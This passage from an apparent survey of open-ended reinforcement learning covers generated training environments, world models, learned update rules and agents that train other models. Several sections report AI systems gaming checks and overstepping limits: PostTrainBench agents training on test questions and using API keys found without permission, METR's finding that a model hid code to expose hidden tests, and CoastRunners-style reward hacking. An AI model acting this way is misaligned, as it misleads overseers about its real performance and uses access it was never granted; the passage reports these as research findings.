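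Designers can also build tasks and environments together. If a program picks them separately, it may ask the agent to open a red door in a maze without doors. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while agents trained on pairs chosen using an estimate of regret did much better. One version started from a single room with one object and a one-step instruction, and reached comparable final results by repeatedly altering both the maze and the instruction. Some of these alterations resembled hindsight relabelling, in that if the agent completed half an instruction, that half became a new problem.

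All these designers choose values for parameters that people defined. Parker-Holder (2022) points out in *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* that such a system will eventually stop making progress, once the agent can solve every task those parameters allow.

### Environments written as programs

A programming language is a much larger format than a set of blanks, since any environment that a computer can simulate is also a program. In OMNI-EPIC, a system from 2024, a language model writes environments as code, and a second model with frozen weights judges which ones are interesting enough to keep. SPADE, which Liu, Yu and colleagues released in August 2026, goes further by training the designer. A single language model plays both roles:

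1. As designer, it receives a document, a skill to exercise and some earlier environments that had high regret. It writes a Python program with a function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward.
2. The system loads the program and tries a few actions. If the program crashes, the designer tries again, up to five times in total.
3. The same model reads the program's code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may describe a strategy but must not give the answer.
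4. As agent, the model plays the environment 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it. It never sees the code.
5. The gap between the two average returns is the estimated regret. Training then updates the shared weights for both roles, using only the attempts without the hint to train the agent.

In one environment with an audio task, the agent's average return was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. The hint narrowed the search to a range of settings that the agent otherwise reached only after repeated failures. The hinted agent plays the same role as the antagonist in PAIRED. The estimated regret is zero if an environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the agent has mastered it, because the hint isn't needed.

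The reward used in training has a second part, based on the agent's win rate w:

reward = 0.4 × (regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + 0.6 × (closeness of w to the range 0.4 to 0.6)

The regret part reaches its maximum at a gap of 0.15. The difficulty part is highest inside the range and falls away over the next 0.25 on either side. The following table applies the formula to the audio task, to another of the paper's examples and to an invented one, assuming that the average return without the hint equals the win rate:

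| Environment | Without hint | With hint | Regret part | Difficulty part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Fibre task | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Invented task with a useless hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The fibre task has the highest possible regret, but the designer would get more reward for an environment of middling difficulty with a hint that doesn't help. More of the reward therefore comes from the familiar preference for tasks that the agent solves about half the time than from regret, although the paper presents the method as regret maximisation. Regret then helps choose between environments of suitable difficulty.

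Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, the agent would perform as well as possible in every valid environment without hints. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the agent's return to the best it could achieve, but real hints are less reliable. With the two smaller models they trained, the measured gap was below zero for long stretches, meaning that the agent did worse with hints.

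The proof also doesn't account for the possibility that a designer could widen the gap by withholding information from the agent and putting it in the hint. During training, the share of physics environments that stated the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the designer learned to write harder environments. They are probably right about environments where the agent can work out the formula by experimenting, but in the others the designer has only learned to withhold information.

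### What SPADE's gains depend on

The main experiment used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The designer wrote text-based games, and the team tested the agent on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning puzzles, none of which appeared in training. The average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built environments and the best of the fixed sets, raised the score from 50.2 to 53.0. RLVE adjusts the difficulty of its environments as the learner improves, so it is a fairly demanding comparison.

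The gains were uneven. The score rose from 45.0 to 63.3 on mathematical puzzles in the Reasoning-Gym benchmark, but by only about one point on two sets of competition mathematics problems. SPADE led RLVE by 5.3 points with the largest model but only about 1.6 with the two smaller ones. Part of the larger lead arose because RLVE lowered the largest model's scores on competition mathematics.

In a second experiment, the designer wrote simulated software tools, each with a user who gives three to five instructions, one after another. The largest model's score rose by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, the benchmark whose tasks most resembled these environments, and by 3.6 to 5.7 points on two others. The team had written the designer's instructions with this kind of benchmark in mind, but the designer saw none of the test problems.

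The team then removed or replaced parts of the system in the games experiment:

| How the 30-billion-parameter model trained | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Fixed environments written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| RLVE's 400 hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| SPADE without its memory of past environments | 53.2 |
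| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with two skill categories instead of six | 53.7 |
| SPADE with a different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| SPADE without memory or training of the designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

Removing the memory, the documents or four of the skill categories cuts the gain by more than half. The documents matter because a designer without them soon repeats itself, as SPADE's designer did with its rotating mazes. A version with documents but without memory or a trained designer had a variety score of 70, compared with 68 for the full system, so the variety comes almost entirely from the documents. Without them, variety rose for a while during training and then collapsed, and the agent's benchmark scores peaked at about the same time as variety did.

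The value of training the designer is harder to judge because no run removes only that training. The closest run also removes the memory, and it scored 40.5, ten points below the starting model. An untrained designer can't by itself explain that drop, because the same untrained model wrote the fixed set that led to a score of 51.4. Something else presumably went wrong in that run.

It is also unclear how much the hints contribute. The other designer reward in the table uses no hints, but it is flawed because it can score an environment the agent always solves as highly as one it never solves. A run with the difficulty part alone would have been a better test. Liu and colleagues also picked the best point in each variant's training by its score on the same eight benchmarks, so all of these results are somewhat optimistic.

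There is more direct evidence that the designer adapted to the agent. The share of environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%, even though the agent was improving and the designer's instructions stayed the same. So the designer got better at choosing difficulty, but its programs stayed the same size, at about 320 lines and 13 hidden variables.

Liu and colleagues fixed a good deal in advance:

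- the six skill categories, from logical deduction to causal inference, with three in use at a time;
- a collection of 10,000 documents on mathematics and 5,000 on science;
- the form of an environment, including its two functions and a total reward between 0 and 1;
- the checks that a program must pass;
- the designer's reward formula, with its target range for the win rate;
- the learning algorithm, which the authors list among the system's limitations.

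SPADE therefore generates new environments using a format and a criterion that people set. The format is far more open than a grid of walls, but the designer can't add a seventh skill or change the target success rate from one half.

### A generator that doesn't learn

A simpler approach is to generate a large set of environments once and train on it. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg et al., 2026) does this for agents that work on a computer by typing commands. A language model with fixed weights writes a task, such as analysing a log file, and the exact result expected. It then defines a small virtual computer with the necessary files and writes tests to check its starting and final states. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the system discards the task if every attempt fails.

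About half the candidates failed this last check, which left 3,255 tasks. The agents earned 1 for passing the final tests and 0 otherwise. On new tasks from the same generator, the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 10.7% to 53.3%. On TerminalBench 2.0, a harder benchmark written by people, the gains were much smaller:

| Model | New generated tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
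| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, already trained on terminal tasks | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

TerminalBench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Qwen2.5's gain there is about one more task solved. The best model often failed by repeating the same commands until it ran out of turns. In other cases it lacked knowledge of a specialised field such as bioinformatics, and practice with files and logs is unlikely to teach that.

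The check by o3 ensures that every task has a solution, but it also limits how hard the tasks can be. The system discards any task that o3 can't solve, including valid ones that would suit a stronger agent. Of the tasks that remain, o3 solved half on all 16 attempts. This limit hardly matters for models with a few billion parameters, but a model as capable as o3 would have much less to learn. Keeping harder tasks would require a stronger solver or another way to recognise tasks that are hard but possible, a problem that also affects regret estimates.

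### The people who build environments

Companies and researchers still build many training environments by hand. Liu and colleagues, citing TechCrunch and PYMNTS reports from 2025 and 2026, write that major AI laboratories have been considering spending more than $1 billion a year on environments, and that startups have raised sums of $100 million or more to supply them. These budgets are only under consideration, but they suggest that laboratories do not expect automatic generators to meet their needs soon.

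The steps in *Endless Terminals* illustrate the work of building a training environment. Someone has to think of a realistic task, create the files or simulated application it needs, and write a verifier that accepts every correct solution and rejects everything else. Someone then has to attempt the task to check that it is possible. *Endless Terminals* says that building environments by hand has limited existing sets of terminal tasks to a few hundred at most, too few for reinforcement learning. One way to save labour is to start from work that people have already done. SWE-Gym, for example, turned problems reported by software users into 2,438 programming tasks with tests.

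The verifier seems to be the hardest part to get right. SPADE's instructions for writing simulated software list mistakes that had made environments useless. In one example, the user asks for a visit next week, but the check requires a date on or after 22 January, which the agent cannot know. In another, a step requires at least five monitors in stock when the program starts with eight, so the agent passes without doing anything. A third check looks for the word "laptop" in the wrong kind of list and can never pass. An agent can learn to exploit checks that are too lenient and learns nothing from checks that always fail.

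These instructions are several pages long, include a complete worked example, and contain much of what a person would learn from building environments by hand. SPADE saves people from writing thousands of programs, but it still relies on someone who knows how such programs go wrong.

### Worlds without a program

Some systems generate environments directly instead of writing code for them. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that generates an interactive 3D world from a description and produces new images as the user moves around. Its worlds can serve as training environments for SIMA 2, an agent for 3D games and other virtual worlds that DeepMind built on its Gemini language model. Liu and colleagues report that SIMA 2 learned new skills in environments it had not seen before, including some that Genie 3 generated.

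Genie 3 generates the world, another model sets the tasks, the agent SIMA 2 attempts them, and a fourth model scores the attempts. Other models, rather than the agent or people, therefore decide what the agent practises and whether it succeeded. People chose the models and decided how to connect them.

A generated world of this kind can look much richer than a SPADE program, but it is harder to score. In a program, a variable records whether the agent is holding the key, and the reward can depend on that variable. Genie 3 produces images, so the scoring model has to judge from those and may be wrong. The network may also predict something that would not happen. Systems where a language model imitates software tools have the same trade-off. Simia, from 2025, trains agents on a language model's descriptions of what a tool would return, without running the tool. This avoids the work of building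 the tool, but the agent may learn from results that the real tool would never produce.

Mead and colleagues suggest combining such networks with regret estimates, so that a designer could steer a model like Genie towards scenes that are difficult for the agent. The designer would first need a way to tell whether a scene is difficult or just inconsistent.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's objection to synthetic data also applies to generated environments. It fits their *big world hypothesis* that in many problems, the world is vastly larger than the agent. The agent can't observe everything that matters or store the right action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them as its circumstances change.

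A simulator leaves out almost everything, and an agent that trains in it may depend on regularities that exist nowhere else. Generating more environments doesn't obviously help, because they may all leave out the same things. SPADE's designer model can only write programs based on what it learned in training or the documents it is given. If neither source includes the fact that cheap sensors drift as they warm up, none of the sensors in its physics games will drift.

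The usual reply is that a simulator doesn't have to contain the whole world to be useful. Pilots practise engine failures in flight simulators that leave out nearly everything except the aircraft and its surroundings. A simulator is useful if the skills learned in it work elsewhere, which researchers can measure by testing an agent on tasks from another source. After SPADE's agent played invented games, its score on a science benchmark written by experts rose from 70.4 to 75.8. If its environments had mostly misled it, the score should have stayed the same or fallen.

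The results for *Endless Terminals* are less encouraging. All three models improved far more on the generator's own tasks than on human-written ones. Some of this gap is because TerminalBench 2.0 is harder, but a gap would also appear if the models had partly learned patterns specific to one generator's tasks.

The limits of these tests support Javed and Sutton's position. A science question with four possible answers is a small world too, with nothing hidden and a fixed standard of success. Transfer from games to such questions shows that generated environments can teach general skills, but it gives little evidence about how an agent would perform over months in changing conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks measure performance on fixed tasks. SPADE's designer also adapts only during training, so once the weights are frozen, the agent can't revise what it learned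 in the simulator when the world differs from it.

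## Can an agent choose its own world model and learning algorithm?

An agent that keeps updating its own world model can correct it when the world differs from the simulator. Whether this counts as choosing its model depends on what "model" means. The word can mean the agent's predictor of its environment or, as in "language model", the network that makes up the agent. This network learns by an *update rule*, which turns experience into new weights. In the corridor, the update rule determines how much one visit without a reward lowers the robot's estimate of the right-hand room's reward.

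### Planning with a learned predictor

Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, set the pattern for agents that learn a world model as they go. A Dyna agent repeats four steps:

1. Take an action in the real environment and record the result.
2. Update the value estimates using that result.
3. Update the world model using the same result.
4. Generate some imaginary steps with the world model, and update the value estimates using those too.

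Suppose a robot walks along 20 squares and finds a reward at the end. A simple learner updates each square's value from the value of the next square, so the first trip changes only the last square's value. Each later trip carries the reward's effect back one more square, reaching the start on the twentieth trip. After the first trip, a Dyna agent can instead replay the steps in its world model. If it picks among the 20 remembered steps at random, it needs about 380 simulated updates on average to reach the start, but no second trip. This is worthwhile whenever computation is easier to obtain than real experience.

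DeepMind's MuZero (2019) replaced the remembered steps with a neural network. The network compresses what the agent observes into a hidden state s, and for any action a it predicts the next hidden state and the reward: (s′, r) = g(s, a). It also predicts a value and a list of promising moves from each hidden state. Before every real move, a tree search uses these predictions to look ahead. The network learns to predict rewards, values and moves, but not to reproduce the screen, so it can leave out details that don't affect play.

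Parker-Holder describes MuZero as having learned the rules of the game along with its own strategies, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero was given the rules. That is true of how MuZero looks ahead, but people still supplied the program that ran the real games.

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use the world model to train a policy, not to search before each move. The first three versions cycled through acting in the environment, fitting the world model to the new records, and practising inside the model. Dreamer 3 learned this way to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples.

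### Dreamer 4 learns from other people's play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play *Minecraft* without acting in the real game during training. Its world model has 2 billion parameters and learns from 2,541 hours of gameplay that paid players recorded for OpenAI. The network first learns to predict video from mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular tool. Finally, the policy starts from a recorded scene and practices inside the world model, with rewards supplied by the reward predictor. Reinforcement learning changes only the small parts of the network that output actions and values.

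The team then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and learned by imitation alone made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest items.

Dreamer 4 therefore has a much better world model than its predecessors but less control over its training data. All its real experience came from human play, and it generates only the imaginary experience itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey whose later editions cover Dreamer 4, compares this method to the training of language models, which also learn from a large body of human data before practising on their own output.

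People also chose how far ahead the agent looks. The discount factor is γ = 0.997 per action, and the agent takes 20 actions a second, so a reward 17 seconds away counts for about a third of its full value. An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to find a diamond, and a reward that far away counts for less than one part in 10³⁰ of its full value. The agent reaches diamonds only because the team gave it a fixed sequence of nearer tasks, each with its own reward.

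### How a policy exploits errors in its model

A policy that trains inside a world model receives high rewards for good plans, and also for plans that the model wrongly rates as good. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that each have an actual return of 1, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 on average, but that plan will still return 1. Searching through more plans makes the problem worse, because the search finds larger errors.

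David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018, when they trained an agent inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It scored about 2,000 in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Adding randomness to the model's predictions made this trick harder to learn and improved the agent's score in the real game.

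An online agent can correct such errors by acting on them. Dreamer 4 couldn't do this during training, so its designers took several precautions. They trained the video predictor on ordinary stretches of play rather than selected successes, because a predictor trained mostly on successes will predict success too often. They also hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts the video. Otherwise it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, whatever the player does. Finally, they penalized the policy for departing from what the human players did, which limits how far it can stray into situations the recordings don't cover.

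People completed 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside the world model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model still makes errors. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time. A policy could conceivably learn to wait for a useful item to appear.

### Collecting data where predictions disagree

An agent that can act may look for its model's errors on purpose. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains several predictors on the same experience from different starting weights. The agent's intrinsic reward is their disagreement:

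r = (1/K) · Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

where μₖ is the prediction of the k-th of K predictors and μ̄ is their average. If five predictors expect a ball to stop at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres, the reward is 8. If all five expect 6, it is zero. Random static on a television gives little reward in the long run, because each predictor learns to expect the same average grey.

The agent computes this reward inside its world model, so it can plan a route to a place where it expects its predictors to disagree, whereas an RND agent receives its bonus only for places it has already reached. Disagreement can miss errors because the predictors share a design and a set of records. They may all be wrong in the same way, as every hypothesis about the eight switches was when the lamp needed two of them.

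Offline methods often subtract disagreement from the reward instead of adding it, to keep the policy away from parts of the model that the agent can't check by collecting more data. Whether an agent should seek or avoid what its model is uncertain about therefore depends on whether it can still collect data.

| System | What training determines | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna | The record of what each action leads to, and the values | The value update and the number of imaginary steps per real one |
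| MuZero | The hidden states and the predicted rewards, values and moves | The network's architecture, the losses and the search procedure |
| Dreamer 4 | The video and reward predictors, the policy and the values | The recordings, the tasks and their order, the architecture, the losses and the discount |
| Plan2Explore | The predictors and the exploring policy | The number of predictors, the formula for disagreement and the length of imaginary rollouts |

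In all four, the world model learns by reducing prediction error. In all but Dreamer 4, reward maximisation affects what the model learns through the agent's actions, which determine the training data. None of the agents can decide that a different kind of world model would work better.

### Learning the update rule

It is easiest to change how an agent learns when its update rule has a few adjustable numbers, such as a step size. Parker-Holder's thesis describes methods that train a population of agents in parallel and adjust these numbers during training, without changing the rule itself.

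Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether an automated process could go further and replace basic ideas such as value functions, which researchers had worked out by hand over many years. Their successor system, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It has two loops:

- inner loop: θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(θ; η)
- outer loop: η′ = η + β · ∇J(θ′)

Here θ is the agent's weights, and L is the loss, defined by the update rule η, that the agent reduces. J is the return of the updated agent, α and β are step sizes, and each ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights being changed. The outer loop calculates how a small change in the rule would have changed the agent's return after learning.

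Suppose an agent's whole policy is one number θ, its return is 9 − (θ − 3)², and its learning rule adds η times the slope of the return to θ. At θ = 0, the return is 0 and the slope is 6. With η = 0.1, one update moves the agent to θ = 0.6 and a return of 3.24. With η = 0.11, the same update would move it to θ = 0.66 and a return of 3.52. The outer loop therefore raises η until it reaches 0.5, at which point a single update from θ = 0 takes the agent to θ = 3 and the best return, 9.

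DiscoRL replaces η with a neural network, called the *meta-network* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*, project web page). The meta-network starts out random, so the first agents that use it learn nothing useful. Each agent in a large population plays its own game and learns with the shared meta-network, and the outer loop uses the agents' scores to improve the meta-network. The agents also output a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what they should predict. After training, these numbers carried information about large rewards to come and about how random the agent's future choices would be.

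The team trained one rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games, and then a second, Disco103, on those games plus two more collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. According to Oh and colleagues, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. These included games that neither rule had trained on, such as *NetHack*, a dungeon game, and *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle. Performance improved with more, and more varied, training games. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

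Results from two small studies by other researchers are more mixed. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master Atari games a decade earlier. DQN did better on four of six small tasks, and Disco103 did better on the other two. Gaspard used short training runs and small networks that read the game's memory instead of its screen, which is far from the conditions in which DeepMind discovered Disco103. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well the rule transfers to new conditions than of how well it works on full-sized problems.

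Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared how well Disco103, a discovered learning rule, and DQN recovered when the controls of a simple catching game switched direction midway. When both agents stored the same amount of old experience for retraining, DQN did slightly better, and clearing the storage at the switch increased its lead. Disco103 had appeared to recover much better when the agents stored different amounts, but this was because they kept outdated experience for different lengths of time.

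A DiscoRL agent learns by a rule it is given, not one it chooses. The outer loop changes that rule to raise the population's scores. This is reward maximisation in a strict sense, but the optimiser is outside the agents. Once discovery ends, the rule's weights are fixed. People also set the outer objective, which is the return on games they picked. If the controls in those games never change, a rule that can't adapt to such a change scores no worse for it. Luo therefore suggests that the objective should include longer lifetimes, changing reward scales and environments that never reset.

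Gaspard tried to remove one of the human choices, the list of games, by training a learning rule on 16 environments made from random neural networks. The trained rule produced better agents than the untrained rule on all 26 games in the study, so training on invented environments can improve a learning rule. However, it did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Gaspard also still designed the family of random networks and kept only environments in which a standard algorithm could learn.

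Another approach uses a language model to write the learning rule as code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), candidate algorithms can change the loss and add training objectives, but the policy network's size and the optimiser stay fixed to keep the comparison fair. The language model proposes rules because it is asked to, and their scores determine which ones survive.

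### A language model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data, sometimes with instructions on how to train. This output is called a *self-edit*. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes new text based on it. A training program then fine-tunes the model on this text, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The score is the reward for the self-edit, so reinforcement learning makes useful kinds of self-edit more likely.

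Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's data worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a second experiment, on simplified ARC puzzles, the model also picked its learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which tokens counted towards the loss.

SEAL resembles SOAR's teacher, which was rewarded for a student's improvement, except that SEAL's model is both teacher and student. The model arguably chooses how it learns, because its choices change its own weights and it adjusts them based on the results. Its choices are narrow, though. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL restricts it to training data and a few settings. SEAL also uses a fixed template and a fixed method of turning the data into new weights.

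### Agents with the job of training a model

Language-model agents have the widest range of choices when they are given a computer and asked to train another model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent gets no starter code, finds or writes its own training data, and picks its own method. It must not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

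In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. It collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but ran out of time 38% of the way through. It then cut the set to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and trained again with 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in API fees.

Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-following versions of the models scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain may reflect better formatting of answers, since the base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version, although the agent was preparing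 the model only for that test while Google was training a general assistant.

Newer models do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.5% untrained and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 23.2%, which averages four base models. The gap to the official version varies a lot by subject. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored higher on function calling (93.5% against 84.0%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

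A PostTrainBench agent chooses its data and method because a prompt asks it to. Its own weights don't change, and a good result doesn't make it more likely to choose the same method next time. Earlier reinforcement learning probably helped make it a capable programmer, but that training rewarded it for other tasks. Even so, some agents behaved as if only the score mattered. They trained on test questions, downloaded finished models, or generated data with API keys they had found and had no permission to use.

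The distinction may not last. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of such tasks for collecting records of agents at work. Developers can then train a model on them to teach it the skill. If they keep only the records with the best scores, an agent's choice of training method will itself result from selection by score.

### When there is a score to improve

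Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a similar job aimed at safety. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and try to train a small model out of a faulty behaviour, such as flattering the user or complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents work on each of ten behaviours for up to 48 hours. An agent reads the literature and the other agents' results, writes up a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and receives a score.

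The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement achieved, so raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 counts as 0.5. The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. This discourages methods that improve results on one benchmark and neglect another, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for two scores of 0.5. The system rejects methods that noticeably damage general ability, and agents may not copy answers from a stronger model.

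For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

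The agents had great freedom in choosing methods but used little of it. On the flattery task, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach adapted from earlier research. Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference to the final score. The agents cheated in about 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

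In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the safety audit used to guide the work, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could choose only the data, not the training method. It was also helping to train another model rather than improving itself, but this is close to what some people expect when they predict that AI systems will build their successors.

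All of this depends on benchmarks that measure the right thing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much safety research lacks such benchmarks, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### When there is only a question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on research with no score to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to GPUs for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

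They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, for reasons other than the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a bug in the surrounding software and a deadline extension. The authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing the design. Both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, despite encouragement to use it.

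Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced similar failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them.

These results fit those of Chen and colleagues. The same model, Opus 4.8, did well when a separate program scored each attempt within an hour or so, and badly when it had to judge for itself whether an approach was worth pursuing. Other successes that Kirgis and colleagues list also came on tasks where attempts were scored. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modifies its own code but keeps new versions according to their results on programming benchmarks. Parts of its search procedure also stay fixed.

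Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could provide the missing score and so let reinforcement learning train agents for open-ended research. Their agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, which matches the human verdict. But none of the drafts was good, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

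## Where does the reward come from?

A judge of research quality would need a standard for good research, and every other source of reward needs a standard too. The agents described so far earned their rewards from game scores, Lean, Python, hidden answers and votes among their own attempts. Each kind of source can go wrong in its own way:

| Source of the reward | Who or what sets the standard | Typical failure |
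|---|---|---|
| A hand-written formula | The programmer | The formula leaves out something the programmer wanted |
| A program that checks answers | Whoever wrote the tests or reference answers | The agent passes the check without doing the task |
| A model of human preferences | The people who compared outputs | The model overrates some bad outputs |
| Reward code from a language model | Whoever wrote the measure that selects the code | The measure is wrong, or nobody has one |
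| The agent's own confidence or majority vote | What the agent already believes | Confident errors get stronger |
| A measurement of the environment | Whoever chose what to measure | The reading improves but the thing it stands for doesn't |

### Writing the reward by hand

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles hitting them while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called *reward hacking*.

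The agent's designers had assumed that points would track progress in the race. Outside games there are usually no points, so someone has to put a number on everything that matters. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from Michael Littman and colleagues, who found it hard to say how much to penalize a household robot for scuffing a wall or dropping a fork. If the reward formula omits the wall, the robot has no reason to avoid scuffing it.

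Designers also use rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, which can give it more ways to collect reward without reaching that goal. Suppose the corridor robot gets 0.1 for every step towards a door. It can step forward and back forever, earning 0.1 on each forward step. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) avoids this, where Φ is any score for how promising a state is. With γ = 1 and a Φ that rises by 0.1 per step, a step forward earns 0.1 and a step back loses 0.1, so returning to the same spot earns nothing overall. The bonus never changes which policies are best, though it can make them much easier to find.

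### Checking answers

A program that checks answers only has to recognise success, so it doesn't need to assign a value to every outcome. The proof checker Lean does this about as well as any program can, since its rules define what a valid proof is. Most checkers test only a sample of what matters. For example, if the task is to write a sorting function and the tests use three particular lists, a program that stores those three answers and returns them will pass.

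METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how much this can distort a result. It usually measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

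| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but they show that the result can change more than twentyfold depending on whether an exploit counts as success. METR also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

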